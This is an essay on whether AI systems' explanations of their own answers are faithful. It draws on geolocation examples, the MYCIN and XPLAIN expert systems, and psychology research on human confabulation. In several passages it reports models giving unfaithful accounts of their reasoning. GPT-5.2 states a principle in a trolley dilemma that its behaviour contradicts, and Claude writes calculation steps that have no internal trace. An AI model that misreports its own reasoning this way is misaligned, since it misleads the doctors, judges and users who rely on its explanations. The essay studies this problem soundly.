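# Can AI systems explain their own conclusions, and does explaining depend on language?

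## What counts as a good explanation of a conclusion

A self-explanation is an AI system's statement of why it gave its own answer. Chatbots, which run on language models, produce them on request. Language models learn from very large amounts of text how to continue whatever text they receive, and many now accept pictures too. If someone asks one why it suggested a diagnosis or marked down an essay, it will write a reason, usually a clear one, but that reason may have had nothing to do with the answer. Doctors, judges and programmers who rely on such systems have an interest in knowing whether it did, and researchers in explainable AI have spent years looking for ways to find out.

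In an invented example, a traveller uploads an old photograph to a chatbot and asks which country it shows. The picture has a two-lane road, spruce trees, a red wooden house and some water. The chatbot answers "Norway". When the traveller asks how it knew, it replies that it could tell from the yellow line down the middle of the road.

The yellow line is a decent reason to choose Norway over Sweden, because Norway paints the line between opposing lanes yellow and Sweden paints it white. A player of GeoGuessr, the online game of placing street-level photographs on a map, would find it convincing. But it could still be false that the line led the model to its guess. Perhaps the model relied on the trees and the house, or on a location tag inside the image file, and would have answered "Norway" even if the line had been white.

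A model can produce a reason of this kind without seeing the evidence. *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026) collected 800 written explanations from three top-ranked GeoGuessr players and scored models' explanations, out of 100, by how closely they matched the players'. In one test, a language model was told the country and city of each photograph but not shown the photograph, and was asked to write down visual clues. Its invented clues scored 18, close to the 24 and 22 scored by two small models that did see the photographs, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3-VL. Explanations taken from random other places scored 2.

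In *Watching o3 guess a photo's location is surreal, dystopian and wildly entertaining*, Willison (2025) describes giving o3, an OpenAI model, a photograph he had taken outside a bar in El Granada, California. After more than six minutes of zooming and cropping, o3 returned a table of clues: a Californian licence plate, poppies, pastel cottages and low green hills. It guessed Cambria, about 200 miles away, with the El Granada area as its second choice. Willison later learned that o3 had had access to his rough location. The table listed sensible clues but not this location, so nobody could tell from it how much each had contributed to the guess.

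### Faithful, plausible and useful

An explanation can be good in at least three ways. It is *faithful* if it names what produced the answer. It is *plausible* if it sounds right to its audience, whether or not it is faithful. It is *useful* if it helps its audience do something.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished faithful explanations, which give the real basis for a prediction, from plausible ones, which people find convincing. Researchers on language models now use this distinction. Jacovi and Goldberg took the terms from earlier papers and complained that the field kept confusing the two. They worry about a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a reason, and assumes that the prediction was really based on that reason. If the reason is convincing but false, the judge may be worse off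 than with no reason at all.

People therefore cannot rate faithfulness by reading explanations, because anyone who could see that an explanation matched the model's workings would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Ratings by readers and comparisons with what an expert would have written measure plausibility. The GeoRC scores also measure plausibility, since a model could cite the same soil and bollards as the world champion but have got its answer from a location tag. Experts don't agree on one right explanation either. The three players matched one another at only 57 out of 100 because each picked out different clues.

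An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. The traveller who hears about yellow lines has learned a real way to tell Norway from Sweden, even if the model never used it. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that justifies its verdict on a text by highlighting random but meaningful words whenever the verdict is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would do better with the highlights than without them, but would learn nothing from them about how the program reached any verdict.

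*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) calls explanations "actionable" if they help people decide and act, and holds that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one. That seems right for a developer who wants to repair the model or an applicant who wants to contest its decision, but too strong for the traveller. The paper also recommends treating a model's reasons as arguments for people to weigh, and for that purpose it hardly matters where the reasons came from.

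### Changing one thing at a time

Researchers cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful just by reading it, so they run experiments in which they change one thing in the question and ask it again. They call the changed question a counterfactual.

To test the explanation for the photograph, a tester first changes the centre line from yellow to white, leaves everything else alone, and asks again. If the answer switches to Sweden, the line mattered. If it stays Norway, the explanation is doubtful. The tester then restores the yellow line and changes something the model did not mention, such as the colour of the house or the location tag in the file. If the answer changes now, the explanation left out something that mattered.

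Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, give the example of two patients whose records differ only in age. A model assesses both for heart disease and gives different answers, so a faithful explanation has to mention age. They also report an actual failure by OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which had to choose between driving a car straight on, killing four men, and swerving, killing four women. It drove straight on and explained that, with equal numbers on each side, it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved, although following its stated principle would have meant driving straight on both times.

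One flip of this sort could be an accident, because Mayne and colleagues took only one answer from each model for each question, and a language model can answer the same question differently from run to run. Claude Opus 4.5, a model from Anthropic, behaved similarly on the same dilemma, which makes an accident less likely.

An answer that stays put is harder to interpret. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GeoCloak*, looked for ways to edit photographs so that models could no longer place them. In one of their examples a model placed a street in Columbus, Ohio, and cited a Tiffany & Co. storefront as its main clue. They removed the storefront and the guess stayed at Columbus. They added a plaque with the name of José Martí and it jumped to Coral Gables, Florida. Xu and colleagues take the first result to mean that the model leaned harder on the clues that remained. It would look exactly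 the same if the storefront had never mattered. (They offer the case as an illustration, so it gives no idea how often this happens.)

The yellow line could have the same problem as the storefront. One remedy is to reverse the edit and black out everything except the road. Jacovi and Goldberg describe two similar measures. *Comprehensiveness* is how much the model's output changes when the tester removes the parts of the input that the explanation cites, and *sufficiency* is how closely the model reproduces its original output from those parts alone.

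Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that such tests suit language models, because removing a comma can change an answer, an unnatural edit can make a model refuse to answer, and a model may keep answering from background knowledge after the evidence is removed. These are good reasons to repeat every question and compare the results with those from harmless edits of the same size, but weaker reasons to give up the test. Herrewijnen and colleagues grant that if removing the cited evidence doesn't change the answer, that can count against the explanation.

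Changing an unstated factor can also show that a model didn't need it. Astral Codex Ten's *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius* begins with a beach photograph that o3 correctly traced to a spot in Monterey, California, citing thin evidence such as the colour of the sand. Readers suspected that o3 had used hidden metadata, memories of earlier chats or the sender's internet address. The blog's author then tried old personal photographs, mirrored and re-saved without metadata, nearly all of them from more than a thousand miles away. o3 still correctly placed a heap of rocks with a made-up flag near Gorak Shep in Nepal. Willison ran a similar check with pictures from Madagascar and Buenos Aires and got convincing answers. So the model can locate photographs without the hidden information, though that information may still have helped in El Granada. Neither check shows that the model used sand colour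 or anything else it listed.

### When a written reason can be a cause

Whether a reason could have produced an answer depends partly on when the model wrote the reason. A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) defines the model as taking a sequence of tokens $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ and returning a probability for every token in its vocabulary, $p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_1, \ldots, x_n)$, where $\theta$ stands for the numbers the model acquired in training. The program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence, and runs the model again on the longer sequence, so a reply of two hundred tokens takes two hundred runs.

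In each run, the model turns its input into long lists of numbers and passes them through a fixed stack of layers, each of which mixes in information from earlier positions. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports billions of computations for every word. None of them appear in the reply, though some amount to recognisable steps. For example, Anthropic's model Claude can name Austin as the capital of the state that contains Dallas without writing any intermediate steps. Anthropic researchers found that a representation of Texas was active inside the model on the way to the answer. They then applied the counterfactual test inside the model by replacing this representation with one of California, and the answer changed to Sacramento.

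The model told the traveller "Norway" without writing out any steps, so the answer was a guess, even if a good one. When the traveller then asked why, the model read the whole exchange, including its own answer, and wrote the sentence about the yellow line. An explanation written after an answer cannot have caused it. The explanation can still be accurate, but nothing in the procedure guarantees this, and because "Norway" is already in the text, the model is likely to continue with clues that fit Norway. Talreja and colleagues noticed this pattern in low-scoring explanations, which jump to a country and then give clues that merely justify it, much as people sometimes misreport the reasons for their own choices.

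Suppose instead that the model first writes that the centre line is yellow, that Sweden's would be white, and that the house fits either country, and then answers "Norway". Text that a language model writes before its answer and uses as input when producing that answer is called a chain of thought. The words about the yellow line are part of the input from which the model computes "Norway", so they can help cause that answer.

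A language model can solve some problems only by writing out intermediate steps. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, start from the fact that a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, has a fixed number of layers. One run can therefore carry out only so many steps in sequence, however long the question is. To go further, the model has to write a token and read it back. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved that these intermediate tokens extend what a transformer can compute. The gain is slight if the number of tokens grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, but substantial if it grows in proportion to the length.

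He and colleagues trained small transformers on tasks such as finding the final order of five objects after a long series of rearrangements. Models that wrote down the running result solved series of every length tested, but their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased the writing. The team also tested reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts) to write a long chain of thought before answering. On two sets of mathematics problems, erasing the chain lowered these models' accuracy by between 52 and 82 percentage points. Unlike a guess, a conclusion that a model works out in writing comes with a record of at least part of how the model reached it.

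Naming a country from a photograph is probably a different sort of task. A model may well recognize the country in one run, in which case the chain of thought before the answer might contribute nothing to it. Willison suspected something similar when o3 cropped one photograph 25 times, which he found "a little performative".

Even a chain that helps the model reach its answer may not faithfully describe how it did so. He and colleagues point out that their proofs hold whether or not a person could understand the text. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) adds that later runs may ignore the chain, and proposes comparing the model's direct answer with its answers after its own chain, a correct one, a slightly corrupted one, and irrelevant text of the same length. For the photograph, the corrupted chain could say "white" instead of "yellow", to test whether the answer changes from "Norway" to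 "Sweden".

Anthropic found that the steps Claude writes out are sometimes faithful and sometimes invented. On a problem that needed the square root of 0.64, the written steps matched the internal ones. When Claude was asked for the cosine of a large number, its written steps sometimes included a calculation that the researchers could find no trace of inside the model. Their tools capture only a fraction of what happens inside, so the missing trace is weaker evidence than the match.

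### How much detail an explanation owes

A list of billions of computations would not help the traveller, and nobody asks a person to explain a conclusion by listing neurons. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation approximates the process behind a decision, so it loses information by definition, and a tester who looks for a mismatch will find one. They call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and propose judging whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given task or range of inputs.

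A reasonable standard is a true summary of the factors that made the difference. "The yellow line" meets this standard if the line led to a guess of Norway rather than Sweden, even though the spruces had already ruled out Brazil, but not if the location tag decided the guess. What a summary may leave out depends on the comparison the listener has in mind, and few people who ask why the guess was Norway are comparing it with Brazil. GeoGuessr experts explain their guesses this way. Talreja and colleagues asked their experts to list only distinguishing clues and the places each one points to, such as short bollards with a black cap, which occur in Austria and the former Yugoslav countries. Qwen2.5-VL, one of the weaker models, mostly listed features that could be found anywhere.

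A guess might also depend on thousands of faint patterns in colour and texture, none of which matters much alone. Any short explanation may then give, at best, a small part of the reason for the guess.

### Explaining without words

In *Object-Level Explanations for Image Geolocation Models*, Durrieu, Muller and colleagues (2026) trained a program to sort street photographs into France, India and Japan. It is right about 87% of the time, but it can output only a country. The researchers therefore had to look for its reasons from outside, by covering parts of each picture or leaving only those parts visible. Road markings were among the parts they singled out. People, using language, supplied the explanation for the program's answers. Whether a system without language could explain anything, such as by pointing or drawing, is a separate question from whether the explanations that language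 models write are faithful.

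## MYCIN, a medical program that replayed its rules

Programs could explain their conclusions long before language models existed. In the 1970s a group at Stanford University built MYCIN, which advised doctors on which bacteria might be causing an infection and how to treat it. It was an early expert system, a program that applies rules supplied by human specialists. When MYCIN asked a question, the doctor could type WHY or HOW instead of answering and get an explanation in English.

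These commands grew out of a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history by members of the team, Edward Shortliffe first added a command called RULE, which displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. The team realised that doctors could use it too if it displayed the rule in English. Randall Davis later turned RULE into WHY and added HOW. Almost ten years later, the team surveyed 200 physicians and found that good explanations were the physicians' most important requirement for a program of this kind.

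### One consultation

A MYCIN rule has conditions, a conclusion and a certainty factor, which is a number for how strongly to believe the conclusion if the conditions definitely hold. Under Rule 009, if an organism is gram-negative (the result of a standard laboratory stain) and round, there is strong evidence, with a certainty factor of 0.8, that it is Neisseria.

*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) includes part of a consultation in which MYCIN's goal is to identify a bacterium from a patient's blood. The program works backwards from this goal, a method called backward chaining. It looks up the rules that could identify the organism and checks what information each one requires. Rule 003 compares the organism with the known members of its category, so finding the category becomes a new goal.

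Rule 037 can supply the category. If the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen), and the patient did not catch it in hospital, the rule concludes with a certainty of 0.8 that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli*. MYCIN already has the first three facts. It has no rule for working out the fourth, so in question 15 it asks the doctor whether the infection is hospital-acquired.

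When the doctor types WHY, MYCIN first states how it has interpreted the question, since WHY alone could mean several things. It then prints that the doctor's answer will help determine the organism's category, lists the three facts it has established, and gives the rest of Rule 037. If the doctor types WHY again, MYCIN moves one step up the chain and explains that Rule 003 requires the category to find the organism's identity.

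The HOW command goes down the chain of reasoning instead, to show where a fact came from. Each fact in the printout has a label. When the doctor types HOW 1.3, MYCIN prints that it concluded "facultative" from Rule 027, with certainty 0.8 against 0.2 for the alternative. When the doctor types HOW 1.1 to find the source of the gram stain result, MYCIN replies "You said so" and refers to question 11.

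### Why the answers were faithful

MYCIN's design more or less guaranteed that these explanations were faithful, because WHY printed the same stored rule that had made the program ask the question. The computer ran `(SAME CNTXT MORPH COCCUS)`, and a template turned that into "The morphology of the organism is coccus". Editing a rule therefore changed both the advice and the explanation.

MYCIN answers questions about earlier steps from a record that Scott and colleagues call the history tree. It contains every goal, the rules the program tried for it, whether each rule succeeded, and why any failed. The program can therefore also explain why it did not reach a conclusion. When a doctor asks why it ruled out streptococcus, it prints that only Rule 033 could have led to that identification, and that the rule requires a round organism but this one is a rod. In another exchange, it shows how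 its confidence in *E. coli* rose from 0.3, based on the doctor's own word, to 0.47, 0.55 and finally 0.74 as three rules added evidence.

A doctor could check such an account by changing one fact. If the infection had been hospital-acquired, Rule 037 would fail and no longer provide evidence for the Enterobacteriaceae. Other rules might still support the diagnosis, but the history tree would list them, whereas nobody had such a list for the Tiffany storefront in Columbus.

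But the guarantee did not cover the whole program, because the explanation routines could read the rules but not the interpreter, the code that decided which rules to try and when. Programmers had to write what they knew about the interpreter into the routines by hand. If someone had later changed the interpreter without updating the routines, MYCIN could have printed a false account of why it never tried a rule.

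### What the rules left out

Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, examined why such faithful answers often explained little. His best-known example is a rule against prescribing tetracycline, an antibiotic, to children under eight. The rule exists because the drug settles in developing bones and permanently discolours the teeth, but this reason appears nowhere in the rule or the rest of MYCIN. The program could only print its rules and goals. Internally, WHY meant roughly "which rule uses this fact, and what does that rule conclude?"

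In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls that the rule had puzzled him for years. Soon after joining the project in 1975, he wrote an essay asking why the rule was so hard to understand. He knew what all the words meant but couldn't see why the rule was correct.

The missing reason matters most in unusual cases. Suppose a child has an infection that may be fatal without tetracycline. A doctor who knows that the rule protects teeth can decide to break it, but someone who knows only the rule can't tell whether the drug would just stain the child's teeth or be fatal.

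Still, the printed rule was complete as an account of the *program*. MYCIN's computation used no information about teeth, so an explanation that cited teeth as a step in its reasoning would have taught the doctor more but been less faithful to what the program did.

Doctors often leave out the same steps. Clancey reports that when the team asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians very often couldn't, or gave reasons slowly and tentatively. He thinks this is because the steps in between are the same from patient to patient, so an expert doesn't need to go through them. Students do need them, if only to help them remember the rules, and the steps can do that without being true. For example, medical students long learned that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis because bacteria "eat" glucose. Biologists have since discredited this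 explanation, but it still helps people remember the sign.

Adding causes to an explanation raises the question of where to stop. One could go on to explain how tetracycline gets into bone, which molecules are involved, and how they bond. Clancey's answer is to stop at something the listener already accepts. Most people are satisfied to hear that tetracycline blackens teeth, because they already accept that black teeth are bad.

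The rules also left out strategy, meaning the plan behind the order of the questions. Clancey noticed this while building GUIDON, a program for teaching medical students from MYCIN's rules. MYCIN asks about alcoholism before steroids for no medical reason, though a student might look for one. Alcoholism is in Rule 535 and steroids are in Rule 543, and the program tries the rules for a goal in numerical order, which is the order in which people entered them.

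The order of conditions *within* a rule usually does have a reason, and MYCIN couldn't give that either. Rule 535 applies if the patient has meningitis, the evidence is only circumstantial, the meningitis is bacterial, the patient is over 17, and the patient is an alcoholic. The first three conditions set the context and help steer the program from general diagnoses to specific ones. The age condition keeps MYCIN from asking whether a small child drinks, though in the printed rule it looks like another piece of medical evidence.

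Clancey wrote a program that restated 40 meningitis rules as steps in the course of an infection. Its explanation of the alcoholism rule is that drinking lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and makes the patient more prone to infection. He also reworked MYCIN into a new system, NEOMYCIN, with its strategy written out separately from its medical facts. This took many hours with the people who wrote the rules, because nobody had recorded what each condition was for.

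### XPLAIN and the missing reasons

William Swartout, at MIT, tried to record the reason for each of a program's steps while the program was being written. *XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) compares an expert system to a cook who follows a cake recipe without knowing why it calls for baking powder. The programmer knows the reason for each step but doesn't put it in the code, because the program runs without it.

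Swartout's test case was a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug whose helpful dose is close to its poisonous one. If a doctor typed "why?" when the old version asked for the patient's blood calcium level, it printed that its top goal was to begin therapy, that one step was to check sensitivities, and that it was now checking sensitivity due to calcium. This was true but didn't explain what calcium had to do with digitalis. In informal trials in 1979, medical students and fellows asked for that kind of explanation, and Swartout had to supply it himself.

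XPLAIN writes the advisory program using two kinds of knowledge that people have given it. The first is a set of causal facts. Low potassium, high calcium and too much digitalis each make other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its normal pacemaker, which can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous disturbance of rhythm. The second is a set of general methods, such as reducing the dose when the patient has a finding that can cause the same danger as the drug.

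XPLAIN searches the facts for everything that fits the method, finds low potassium and high calcium among others, writes a piece of code for each, and saves the matches. When a doctor types "why?" at the potassium question, XPLAIN looks up the match behind that piece of code and prints the causal chain, followed by the reduction in dose. If the doctor then asks about calcium, XPLAIN prints a shorter answer that mentions the similarity to potassium.

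These justifications are also faithful, but they describe how the program was written rather than the run the doctor is watching. In one of Swartout's examples, the finished program compares the patient's calcium level, 13, with a threshold of 11 and multiplies the dose by 0.8. XPLAIN used the causal facts earlier, when it wrote the code. A doctor deciding whether to trust the advice probably cares more about those facts than about the multiplication.

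Having to state the reasons also exposed a mistake. The old program treated myxedema, a thyroid disease, as a cause of increased sensitivity to digitalis. That assumption didn't fit the general method, so Swartout and his colleagues went back to the medical literature and found that myxedema slows the kidneys' removal of the drug, which calls for a different correction. The old program's explanations had accurately described the myxedema step, including the mistake.

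XPLAIN recreated major portions of the digitalis program, but not all of it. Its reasons were based only on facts that people had entered, so a false fact would have produced a false justification. Clancey later doubted that anyone could record *the* objective reason for a rule, since people can find any number of rationalizations for or against it as circumstances change.

### When nobody writes the rules

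MYCIN had an exact record of its steps but no command of language. People wrote its English sentences in advance, with blanks for the rule, the organism and the certainty, which the program filled in. To interpret questions typed after a consultation, it used a dictionary of about 1,400 words and about 50 patterns, techniques that Scott and colleagues themselves call "crude". It couldn't follow a conversation, so a doctor had to name the organism again in every question. It could print a rule about alcoholism, but Clancey remarks that it didn't understand what alcoholism is.

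A language model can discuss alcoholism at length, but it has no comparable record of how it arrived at each word. Its developers wrote a procedure for adjusting its numbers in training, not rules for it to follow. The same is true of networks that learn to play games without using words.

A programmer can save every number from a run of a learned network and repeat the run exactly. In one sense this record is more complete than MYCIN's history tree, but nobody can read it. MYCIN's templates worked because a person had decided that MORPH would stand for the shape of an organism. Nobody makes such decisions for the numbers inside a learned network, so a template has nothing to translate. XPLAIN's remedy of saving the programmer's reasons doesn't help either, because no programmer had a reason for any particular number.

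The remaining option is to work backwards from the finished system. Swartout found this idea appealing for ordinary programs because it might work even if the programmer hadn't thought about explanation. But he expected it to take about as much knowledge as writing the program, and warned that the results could be ambiguous. The programs he had in mind at least contained labels such as "serum calcium".

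## People who give the wrong reasons for their own choices

Nobody wrote rules for the human brain either, and people can't read the activity of their own neurons. Yet they readily explain why they took a job or like a brand of soap, usually without feeling that they are guessing. Psychologists have tested such explanations by changing one thing at a time, and found that many were wrong. To judge a language model fairly when it gives a false reason, we have to consider how easily people do the same.

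### Four identical pairs of stockings

The best-known test came about partly by accident. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes what looked like a consumer survey in shops. The researchers had hoped to influence shoppers through the smell of the clothes, but this didn't work. In one version, they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row, asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality, and then asked why.

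From left to right, the pairs of stockings received 12, 17, 31 and 40 per cent of the choices, which works out at 6, 9, 16 and 21 people. Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani give these percentages in *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects*, taking them from a later paper by Wilson and Nisbett. Nobody gave position as a reason. Nisbett and Wilson mention knit, weave and sheerness as plausible reasons for liking a stocking, but the pairs did not differ in any of these. When the interviewers asked directly whether position could have affected their choice, almost everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance suggesting they thought they had misheard the question or that the interviewer was mad.

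The experiment doesn't show which shoppers were influenced by position. If position had made no difference, about 13 people would have chosen each pair, so the result requires only 11 of the 52 to have shifted to the right. Many of the shoppers who denied that position affected them could therefore have been right. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that people in their studies may often have been correct that something else mattered more, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

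The position effect, a preference for items on the right, is also unreliable. Nakajima and colleagues list one study that found it with athletic socks, but only when shoppers were in a hurry. They also list several that found a preference for the middle. In one set of Californian supermarkets, shoppers took 52% of items from the middle of three rows. *The role of the position effect in theory and simulation* (Kuehberger, Kogler and colleagues, 2006) found the preference for the right in only one spatial arrangement. It also found that people could predict this preference if they had enough help imagining the situation.

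Nakajima and colleagues did find a preference for the right in Japan, where diners at a campus cafeteria took about twice as many chopsticks from the right-hand bin as from the left-hand one. They suspect that this is related to which hand people use. In an earlier experiment, Nakajima and other colleagues put a blood-pressure cuff on one arm of each volunteer. The cuff influenced which hand the volunteer used to pick goods off a shelf. Right-hand users took 62% of their items from the rightmost row, and left-hand users took 63% from the leftmost. Nisbett and Wilson had guessed instead that shoppers put off choosing until they have looked at everything, and so favour what they see last. A shopper who said "because it was on the right" would have been closer to the truth than one who praised the knit, but she still might not have known why the right-hand side mattered.

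### Shared theories of what causes what

According to Nisbett and Wilson, people explain a choice by asking themselves which of the things present would be a plausible cause, not by remembering how they made it. They answer from theories they share with everyone around them. Some of these theories are explicit rules, such as stopping when the light turns red. Others come from experience, such as a golfer's knowledge that a bad round makes him grouchy. If someone says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people, he may have just asked himself why people enjoy parties and then checked that the people he most dislikes weren't there.

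In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Learning such pairs doubled the frequency of the intended answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. When the experimenters asked for reasons, the students said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box. Nearly all of them could still remember the word pairs, but they didn't think of the pairs as a cause of their answers.

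When the experimenters suggested that the pairs had had an effect, about a third of the students agreed that they probably had, but these students seem to have been guessing too. For some words, the number of people who said the pairs had influenced them was more than twice the number actually influenced, and for other words it was zero.

If people get their reasons from shared theories, an outsider should be able to supply the same reasons. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by asking women to read a job applicant's file and rate the applicant. They varied five details, including whether she was attractive, had excellent grades, or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Afterwards the readers said how much each detail had influenced them. A separate group of observers never saw the file and only answered general questions, such as how much good looks would affect their liking for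 a person.

For ratings of intelligence, the readers' average reports correlated at 0.94 with the real effects of the five details, and the observers' predictions correlated at 0.98. For ratings of how much they liked the applicant, the readers' correlation was −0.31, and the observers did about as badly. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that an accurate report isn't evidence of introspection unless it is more accurate than an outsider's. Researchers could hold a language model to the same standard by comparing its reports with those of an outsider like GeoRC's clue-writer, which never saw the photographs.

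In a 1978 reply, Smith and Miller objected that Nisbett and Wilson had stated their claim in a way that no evidence could refute, and had used the wrong statistical tests in several studies. They reanalysed the job-applicant data and found clear evidence that the readers had some access to their own reasons. The correlations are consistent with this, because they compare group averages for only five details, and an average can hide a reader who knew exactly what had swayed her. Smith and Miller recommended asking *when* people have access to their reasons rather than whether they do.

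The studies also can't tell us how often people are wrong in daily life, because Nisbett and Wilson deliberately looked for situations in which they expected people to be wrong. (They add that their own predictions about what would matter were no better than the participants' reports.)

### The chicken claw and the snow shovel

In the stocking study, nobody knows which shoppers were swayed by position. Experiments on split-brain patients avoid this problem. Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the main bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of the brain. Afterwards, each half sees only what appears on the opposite side of the patient's view and mainly controls the opposite hand. In most patients, only the left half can speak. An experimenter can therefore show something to one half and question the other.

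The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga describes the most famous of these experiments in MPR News' *The roots of consciousness* (2017). The researchers showed a patient a chicken claw on the right, where only the left half of the brain could see it, and a snowy scene on the left, where only the right half could. They then asked the patient to choose related pictures from a set that both halves could see. The right hand pointed to a chicken, which goes with the claw, and the left hand pointed to a shovel, which goes with the snow.

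The researchers then asked the patient why. Only the left half could speak, so it had to answer. It had seen the claw and could see the left hand pointing to the shovel, but it did not know about the snow. Weber State University's *An Experiment with a Split-Brain Subject* reports that the patient immediately said the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken shed, though "I don't know" would have been a correct answer.

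Psychologists call this confabulation, a sincere but false account of one's own reasons. The patient also explained, correctly, that the chicken went with the claw. A listener who knew nothing about the snow could not have told the true explanation from the false one.

Gazzaniga believes that everyone has an "interpreter" in the left hemisphere. In his view, many separate brain systems produce our behaviour, and the interpreter then composes a story that makes it seem coherent. He told Big Think that this is why we feel unified. The shovel case is strong evidence for part of this claim, that a person can give a fluent, plausible reason for an act when the speaking part of the brain has no information about the cause. It is weaker evidence about people with intact brains, because their speaking half could have received information about the snow.

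According to the *Michael Gazzaniga* page on Kris Yotam's wiki, Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux studied a split-brain patient, P.S., whose right hemisphere could not speak but could read and spell out answers. With such a patient, a researcher could in principle ask the hemisphere that knew the reason for a choice.

### Reasons for a choice nobody made

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) devised a way to detect confabulation in ordinary people. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. On some trials, the experimenter then handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the rejected photograph instead.

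Participants noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps, or 13%, at the time. Adding everyone who claimed in a later interview to have noticed something brings the total to no more than 26%. People who could look for as long as they liked noticed more often than those who had two or five seconds. The similarity of the two faces made no difference overall. Even with unlimited time and dissimilar faces, participants noticed no more than 27% of swaps at the time. Johansson and colleagues call this effect choice blindness.

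Three raters compared the explanations without knowing which photographs had been swapped, and found that people were as confident, detailed and emotional when explaining choices they hadn't made as when explaining choices they had. Some cited a feature that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when the woman they had picked was blonde, so it can't have been the reason for their choice. But others praised a smile while holding a photograph of a solemn face, so they were still reporting something about their original choice. Many descriptions were too general to fit one face better than the other.

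People can therefore miss the swap without inventing a reason. In McLaughlin and Somerville's later study of investment and pension choices, *Choice blindness in financial decision making* (2013), 62% of the responses from people who missed the swap still fitted their original preferences, and only 20% implied a substantial change.

Johansson told BPS Research Digest that interviews afterwards ruled out the possibility that participants had noticed the swaps but were too polite to say so. The effect extends beyond faces. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall, 2010) reports that shoppers who tasted jam or smelled tea noticed no more than a third of the swaps. They noticed no more than half even when the researchers replaced cinnamon-apple jam with bitter grapefruit.

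In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) present choice blindness as a continuation of Nisbett and Wilson's work, which they say many researchers cited but nobody was pursuing. The main advantage of choice blindness experiments over the stocking study is that they can prove a particular person's stated reason false, but they rely on deception. A person holding a photograph she has apparently just chosen has good grounds to believe she chose it, and asking her why invites her to make sense of that choice. A tester could play the same trick on a chatbot by changing its answer from "Norway" to "Finland" in the transcript before asking how it reached that answer.

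### Thinking aloud

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, accept that people often explain themselves badly, but argue that psychologists had been asking them the wrong questions at the wrong time. They say people can report what is in short-term memory, which holds only the few things they are attending to. Someone who multiplies 17 by 45 in her head will at some point be thinking of 315, which is 7 times 45, and can report that number. Someone who adds 3 and 4 just remembers the answer, so she has no steps to report.

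This gives fairly exact conditions for trusting a report. The person must have attended to the information while doing the task, and must report it then or immediately afterwards, before it fades. The question should be open, since someone who hears "Did you use a subgoal?" can say yes without remembering anything. It should also be about one specific occasion, because people asked to describe their general method, or what they would have done in another situation, tend to make up a theory.

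People can't report some of their mental processes, however well the researcher asks. They recognize a familiar object in perhaps a tenth of a second, with no intermediate steps in short-term memory to report. Practice has a similar effect on longer tasks, because steps that a beginner must think about become automatic. When a task gets very demanding, people talk less or stop talking.

Asking people for reasons is different from asking them to think aloud. Ericsson and Simon argue that thinking aloud may slow people down a little but doesn't change the course of their thinking, whereas explaining makes them pay attention to things they would otherwise have ignored. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) suggest that people who try to say why they like a Monet settle on reasons that come to mind easily and sound plausible, and that trying to explain can be disruptive.

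Ericsson and Simon's best evidence comes from experiments in which people stated a rule and then acted on it. In one card-sorting study, people put the card somewhere other than where they had said they would on only 11 of 34,408 trials. In another group of studies, people learned one list of word pairs that linked A to B and another that linked B to C, which helped them learn that A went with C. When experimenters asked informally at the end, nobody reported having used B. In a later study, experimenters showed each word again and asked exactly what had come to mind, and most people mentioned at least one linking word. Fewer people mentioned one after ten extra rounds of practice, as Ericsson and Simon's theory predicts.

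They also object that most of the studies Nisbett and Wilson reviewed left too long a gap between the task and the question. This objection doesn't apply to the stocking study, where the interviewers asked as soon as people had announced their choice. Nisbett and Wilson say the gap was often only seconds in the other studies too, though they agree that a longer delay should make explanations worse, because people forget what was there and fall back on stock reasons. The objection about the question is more convincing. "Why did you choose that pair?" asks for a cause, and if the shoppers never considered position, they could only infer the cause.

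But thinking aloud wouldn't have helped the shoppers either. A shopper who talked as she moved along the table might have said that the last pair felt a little softer. That could be an honest report of her thoughts and still leave out the pair's position. Ericsson and Simon accept that such reports are incomplete, and argue only that the omissions don't discredit what people do say.

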